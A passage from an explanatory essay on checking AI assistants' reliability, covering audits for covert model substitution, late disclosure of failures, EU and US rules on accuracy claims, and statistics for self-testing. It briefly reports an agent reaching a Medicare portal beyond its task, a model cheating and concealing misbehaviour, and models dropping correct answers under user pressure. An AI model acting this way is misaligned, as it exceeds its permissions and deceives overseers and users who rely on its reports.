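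Cai and colleagues also tried methods that compare outputs. Quantisation, a common way to save money, stores a model's numbers less precisely. Programs trained to recognise models by their style could not tell quantised copies from the originals and were right about half the time, as if guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers failed when only a fifth of them came from the substitute. Quantised copies and originals mostly scored similarly on standard benchmarks, which suggests that users often lose little from this substitution. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

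Newer audits are designed to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that sellers could detect specially constructed questions, and proposes a test meant to withstand such evasion. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues address the problem that honest sellers' answers differ because they run the same model with different settings.

Their method requires a copy of the claimed model. For each word of an answer, the copy supplies s, a measure of how improbable that word was. It also supplies H, the average of s to expect at that point, and σ², its variance. Adding these up over the whole answer gives a score:

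z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

Answers from the claimed model should score close to zero. To allow for a seller's settings, the researchers adjust the "temperature", a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. They pick the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. In one version of the test, they flag a seller if more than seven out of 200 answers score above 3.

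Across 26 honest endpoints, the audit wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of batches from any one of them. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the audit used 200 requests and detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. On short answers from one supplier of that release, the audit detected it 33% of the time. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release supplied a quarter of the answers. Mei and colleagues also flagged 79% to 99% of batches from a seller that openly adds its own standing instructions, so a failed audit doesn't prove fraud.

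This audit costs less than 16 cents in requests, but it works only for models published for download. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their main models. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by the tools it chooses, and reports detecting substitution in all 630 pairs of models evaluated. The method still needs a trusted reference for comparison.

Detecting that something has changed is easier than identifying the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares an interface's answers with its own earlier ones, which an ordinary customer could do. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. Monitoring one endpoint this way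 would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They detected 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little more than one per endpoint per year.

However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, reveal the probabilities this method needs. A change it detects may also be an improvement or a harmless hardware update.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. Special processors can certify which model is running, and in their test this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. Customers can't install the hardware themselves, so they rely on providers to do it, including providers that have a reason to hide which model they run.

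### Whether companies disclose failures

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident did not become public until September, so a customer deciding in July whether to let an OpenAI agent work in her company's systems would not have known about it. The incident matters to users who give an agent passwords and expect it to stay within its task, but it is no evidence of how well OpenAI's models read contracts.

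Anthropic's accounts of its quality problems also came late, about six weeks after the first complaints in 2025 and seven weeks after the first change in 2026. Some delay is reasonable, because a company has to find a fault before it can describe it, and publishing details of a security hole too early can help attackers. But users keep relying on the system in the meantime.

Comparing companies by the number of failures they disclose can be misleading. Suppose two providers each have ten serious failures a year. One finds eight and publishes all eight, while the other finds three and publishes one. The public record makes the more careful provider look eight times worse. METR reasons similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had shared internal incidents with its testers. If later models showed much less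 of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to hide it.

Incident reports also leave out most of what the owner wants to know. Companies tend to publish failures that affect many customers at once or involve breaking into somebody else's systems. Probably nobody will report a misread termination clause in one contract, so an assistant with no known incidents may still misread many contracts.

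### What the law requires of accuracy claims

Disclosures required by the European Union's AI Act would answer some of these questions. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum figure.

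These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

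Even then, the owner will probably get nothing from them when she checks a supplier's contract, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts interpret the law but not ordinary contract review by a private firm. If she buys a high-risk system to screen job applicants, she will be entitled to the accuracy information in its instructions as the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. Applicants the system rejects will not receive those instructions. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, but under Article 73 those reports go to the authorities, not to users.

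American regulators have acted against particular claims under general consumer law. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general concluded that its figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that any such figures it advertises will either come with an explanation of what they mean and how it calculated them, or be supported by an independent auditor.

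A rate that low is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on what the company calls "severe". The settlement binds only Pieces, so it gives the owner no rights. She can still ask the seller of any contract assistant the same questions: how many contracts it checked, who checked them, and what it counted as an error.

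In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. As with the sepsis model, the advertised accuracy did not apply to customers' own cases. The FTC ordered Workado to notify customers and to stop making claims about how well such products work without reliable evidence. The order helps the customers who were notified and gives other sellers a reason to test before they advertise, but it came after Workado's customers had already relied on the tool.

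In February 2025, the FTC concluded a case that is closer to the owner's contract. DoNotPay had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features.

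## Tests and checks that users can make themselves

The firm owner can run a small version of the test that, according to the FTC, DoNotPay never ran. She can ask her assistant questions about her old contracts that she already knows the answers to, either because a lawyer once explained a clause or because later events settled the question. Checking its answers gives her the feedback that people in the repeated-use experiments needed in order to learn.

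### Building a small track record

A user testing an assistant on contracts should write down each correct answer before she asks, so that she doesn't mark a wrong answer right because it is fluent. "What is the last day on which I can give notice?" is a better question than "Is this contract risky?", because it has one right answer that is hard to guess. She should ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off and no hint of the answer she expects. Some of the contracts should lack the term she is looking for, because an assistant that reports unlimited liability everywhere would score perfectly if every contract had it.

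She can extend the record by keeping a log as she works. For each claim, she notes the date, the model version if the product shows it, the kind of task, any stated confidence and, later, the outcome. She also has to count the claims whose outcome she never learned. Suppose she has logged 40 answers and knows the outcome of 12, of which 11 were right. That is 92% of the answers with known outcomes, but the accuracy across all 40 could be anywhere from 28% to 98%, depending on how many of the other 28 were right. She would learn more by paying a lawyer to check a few of the unresolved answers, picked at random, than by waiting for disputes to reveal the rest.

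### What a few tests can establish

If a system fails with probability p and the tests are independent, it gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up one time in twenty:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty tests without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of about 14%, or one contract in seven. A hundred bring the limit down to about 3%. For larger numbers of tests, dividing three by the number gives nearly the same result. A single failure raises the limit considerably:

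| Number of tests | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Highest plausible failure rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

A short test is much better at refuting a boast than at confirming one. Suppose the seller claims 95% reliability and the assistant gets 7 of 10 questions right. To compare the claim with a true rate of 70%, she divides the probability of the result under each:

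(0.7⁷ × 0.3³) ÷ (0.95⁷ × 0.05³) ≈ 25

The ten answers favour a true rate of 70% over the seller's figure of 95% by about 25 to 1. If she had thought 95% ten times as likely as 70% beforehand, she should now think 70% about two and a half times as likely as 95%. The answers also favour 85% over 95% by about 12 to 1. She still doesn't know the true rate, because they favour 70% over 85% by only 2 to 1.

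These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Twenty clauses from one supplier's template are closer to a single test, because an assistant that misunderstands the template's definitions may get many of the clauses wrong for the same reason.

She should repeat the test when the provider announces a change to the model, and occasionally between announcements, because the product's performance can change without notice. Suppose she treats three or more failures in 20 as a warning. If the assistant's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 80%, she would get the warning about four times in five. If it had fallen to 90%, she would get it only about one time in three. If it had not fallen, she would get a false alarm about one time in 13. A test of this size can therefore detect a large decline but will probably miss a modest one.

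### Easy and one-sided tests

Easy tests can mislead. The assistant in the earlier example, which reads 95% of routine clauses correctly and 60% of unusual ones, would pass 20 routine tests without an error 36% of the time. Its owner might then trust it with an indemnity it has a 40% chance of misreading. Testing five unusual clauses would be a better use of her time, because the assistant would get all five right only 8% of the time. The clauses whose answers she already knows are probably easier than average, since somebody was able to settle them, so she should look for hard cases on purpose and score them separately from the routine ones. One advantage of her test over a public benchmark is that the developer is unlikely to have trained the model on her private contracts.

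A test can also be one-sided. In 2025, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5 mini, 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked whether each was true or false. It agreed with the published findings 80% of the time. On hypotheses that the research had failed to support, it was right only 16.4% of the time. Those two figures imply that at least three quarters of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored nearly as well. Somebody who tested the chatbot only on true statements would have thought it excellent. (The unsupported hypotheses are not necessarily false, as the researchers acknowledge, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.)

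### Opening the source and running the code

Checking a single answer takes less work than building a record, and some checks are very good at finding one kind of error. Looking up a cited source shows whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Cicek and colleagues mention that the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government after a report was found to contain an invented quotation and references to nonexistent papers, which anyone looking up the references would have noticed.

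A citation is much weaker evidence when nobody opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Trust was lower with random citations than with accurate ones, and participants who checked citations tended to rate the answers lower.

For the owner, the source is usually the contract. If the assistant says that clause 14 lets her leave after a year, she can read clause 14. But that clause may depend on a definition in clause 2 or an exception in an annex, which she may miss if she reads only the clause the assistant cited.

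Users can run code to see whether it crashes or gives an obviously wrong result. If the assistant writes a spreadsheet formula for notice deadlines, the owner can try it on contracts whose deadlines she already knows, including one that ends on 29 February. But tests can catch only the errors they check for. The coding agent mentioned earlier passed 225 tests, but nobody had thought to check where it would upload its work, and it uploaded it to the wrong place.

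### Asking the same question again

Cicek and colleagues gave the chatbot each hypothesis ten times in identical words. It was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%. Its answers varied for the remaining 13%. In a news release quoted by HealthDay (2026), Cicek recalls cases with "five true, five false".

The published figures suggest that repeating a question exposes some wrong answers but not most of them. Where the ten answers varied, any one of them was right about 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, so a change of answer is a useful warning. Where all ten agreed, they were right 84% of the time, a small gain over the 80% for single answers overall. About 70% of all the wrong answers concerned hypotheses that the chatbot got wrong every time, so asking again would not have exposed them.

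Repeating a question can be an even less useful check when the model is more consistent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. Many of the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. These models are old, but in a much smaller check of three newer Claude models, the most consistent, Claude Opus 4.7, was also not the most accurate.

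Changing the form of a question is a harder test than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. A user with a question about a contract could ask "Can I leave after a year?" in one conversation and "Am I bound for longer than a year?" in another. If the assistant says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

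### Asking "are you sure?"

Users can also challenge the assistant within the same conversation, but this adds pressure to agree. The effect is well known from older models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models.

Newer models react very differently when users push back on their answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each time, the user challenged a model's answer and the model answered again. The researchers compared this with an identical conversation without the challenge. On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, mild doubt from the user made Claude Sonnet 4.6 change its verdict 15 percentage points more often, while a fairly confident opposing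 opinion made it do so only 3 points more often. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted more to the opinion (26 points) than to the doubt (4 points). Neither changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

Moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic. Under pressure, one model reworked the sum and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up right answers without showing any work. The amount a model can write before answering again seems to matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an empty challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that such challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones.

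The owner would learn little by asking "are you sure?" Suppose the assistant is right 90 times in 100, and when asked, it keeps 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Of the 88 answers it keeps, 92% are right, barely more than before. Of the 12 it abandons, nine were right. If it never changes its answers, she learns nothing from its firmness. She would do better to point to something specific, such as an exception in the annex, and see whether the assistant can account for it.

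### Asking a second model

A different company's model might not make the same mistake, but when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller collection, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

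The pattern extends to law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user could not tell which one from the vote.

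These percentages apply only when both models are wrong. A user wants to know how often two models that agree are wrong, which also depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. Suppose two assistants each misread 20 of 100 clauses, and each clause has four possible readings. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four clauses and would agree on a wrong reading about once. Comparing their answers would therefore reveal about 19 of the first assistant's 20 errors. If instead both were wrong on 12 clauses and gave the same wrong reading for 60% of those, the comparison would reveal only about 13. The user would still find those 13 errors by checking about 21 disagreements.

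Agreement among several strong models can be better evidence than this suggests. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four calculated an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Models reading a contract could similarly all assume that "month" means a calendar month when the contract defines it as 30 days.

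*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) sensibly concludes from running many models on one application that agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right, while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. In that project, the developers tried a second model for cost reasons, and it disagreed with their usual one about a single piece of work. This exposed an error that they had already accepted.

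The second model also has to be good. *Anchor and Check* (2026) warns that a much weaker checker adds little, and an experiment on reviewing finished work suggests the same. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the best outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so its ability may have mattered more than its independence. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original. Song's records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, which makes those results harder to verify.

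### Whether practice and tools improve users' judgement

Knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough to know when to rely on it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise in which they looked for faults in the AI's verdicts and highlights on eight other reviews, then learned what they had missed.

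After the exercise, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although the researchers had expected them to rely on the AI more selectively. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they accepted it 30% of the time, down from 38%. The exercise may not have caused these declines, because the changes did not differ significantly from those in a group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

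The practice reviews were also unrepresentative, since the AI got half of them wrong but only two in ten of the real ones. Participants underrated the AI before the exercise, estimating that it was right about six times in ten, and they still underrated it afterwards. An owner who tests her assistant only on clauses that have caused trouble could likewise underrate it, and send her lawyer work that the assistant would have done well.

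Unstructured probing can make users trust a chatbot more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated a session of trick questions as a personal audit, and that they tended to look for glaring faults such as political favouritism.

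Some of that increase may have been reasonable, since a person who expected a disaster and found only a minor fault has learned something reassuring. But a few improvised questions cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten, and they have not worked as a test if finding a fault lowers nobody's opinion of the assistant. The owner can guard against this by deciding in advance how many failures would make her stop using the assistant for contracts.

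Tools that make checking easier help the people who use them. McVerry reports that in the experiment with the false health answers, a small icon warning of possible errors did not lower trust. When the researchers offered an optional button that checked the answer against evidence, nearly half of the participants clicked it. It is unknown whether the button would also have led people to trust true answers more.

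Ordinary web access does not solve the problem either, because users may not focus their checking on the doubtful answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and very little on the particular answer.

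Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while those who used web search were not. A second AI system would probably help less in everyday use, because real assistants often make the same errors as each other. In the study, the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, such as the claim that French Guiana has the most forest per person, so another chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them.

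### How often people check

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use chatbots daily and that 38% of employed adults use them for work. There is less data on how often people check the answers. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, about four fifths of whom use chatbots. Of these users, 30% said they check answers regularly, 35% sometimes, and 36% rarely or never. F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits if users look careless. But people also tend to exaggerate their good habits in surveys, so the true rate of checking could be even lower.

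The most common obstacle to checking, named by 37.5% of people, was having no reliable source to check against, which is also the owner's difficulty with her contract. Fewer people (19%) said that checking took too long. Another 34% did not check because the answer already looked good enough. Among people who do check, one in five ask the same chatbot again.

People who used chatbots for many kinds of task were more likely to check rarely or never (41%, compared with 26% of those who kept to certain tasks). Success at one task may make them careless about others, or careless people may use chatbots for more things, but the survey doesn't show which.

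### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would often cost more than the assistant saves. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

If the assistant has a 10% chance of misreading an important clause in a contract, and a lawyer who charges €200 would catch nine in ten such errors, hiring the lawyer is worthwhile when a misreading would cost more than about €2,200. It probably isn't worthwhile for an office coffee contract, but it is for a contract that could bankrupt the user, even if the assistant is wrong only one time in a thousand.

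Testing a sample first makes sense for many similar tasks with modest stakes. Suppose the owner wants an AI system to find the renewal dates in 500 old agreements, and she needs three minutes to check each one. She could check 100 at random in five hours. If all 100 were right, the failure rate would be unlikely to exceed 3%, which would mean at most about 12 wrong dates among the other 400. If each wrong date would cost her €50, she may prefer to risk losing €600 than spend another 20 hours checking. If each could cost €5,000, she could lose €60,000 and should check all the remaining dates.

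After an assistant does well on a test, a user can keep its record up to date by checking a few later answers at random. If its error rate rose to 20% and she checked five answers from each batch of 50, she would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one error in any given batch.

Some work is not worth delegating because checking it means doing the job again. Suppose a business owner asks an assistant to find every clause in a forty-page contract that creates unlimited liability. A lawyer may need only a minute to confirm a clause the assistant marked, but has to read the whole contract to make sure it missed none. If the lawyer charges €300 to review the contract and €280 to check the assistant's review, the owner saves €20 at most. She could instead use the assistant for tasks that are easy to check, such as finding every passage that mentions termination, and leave the full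 review to the lawyer.

A check also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. If the assistant can send a supplier a termination notice from her account, checking the log the next day will not bring the supplier back. She should read the notice before it goes out or send it herself.
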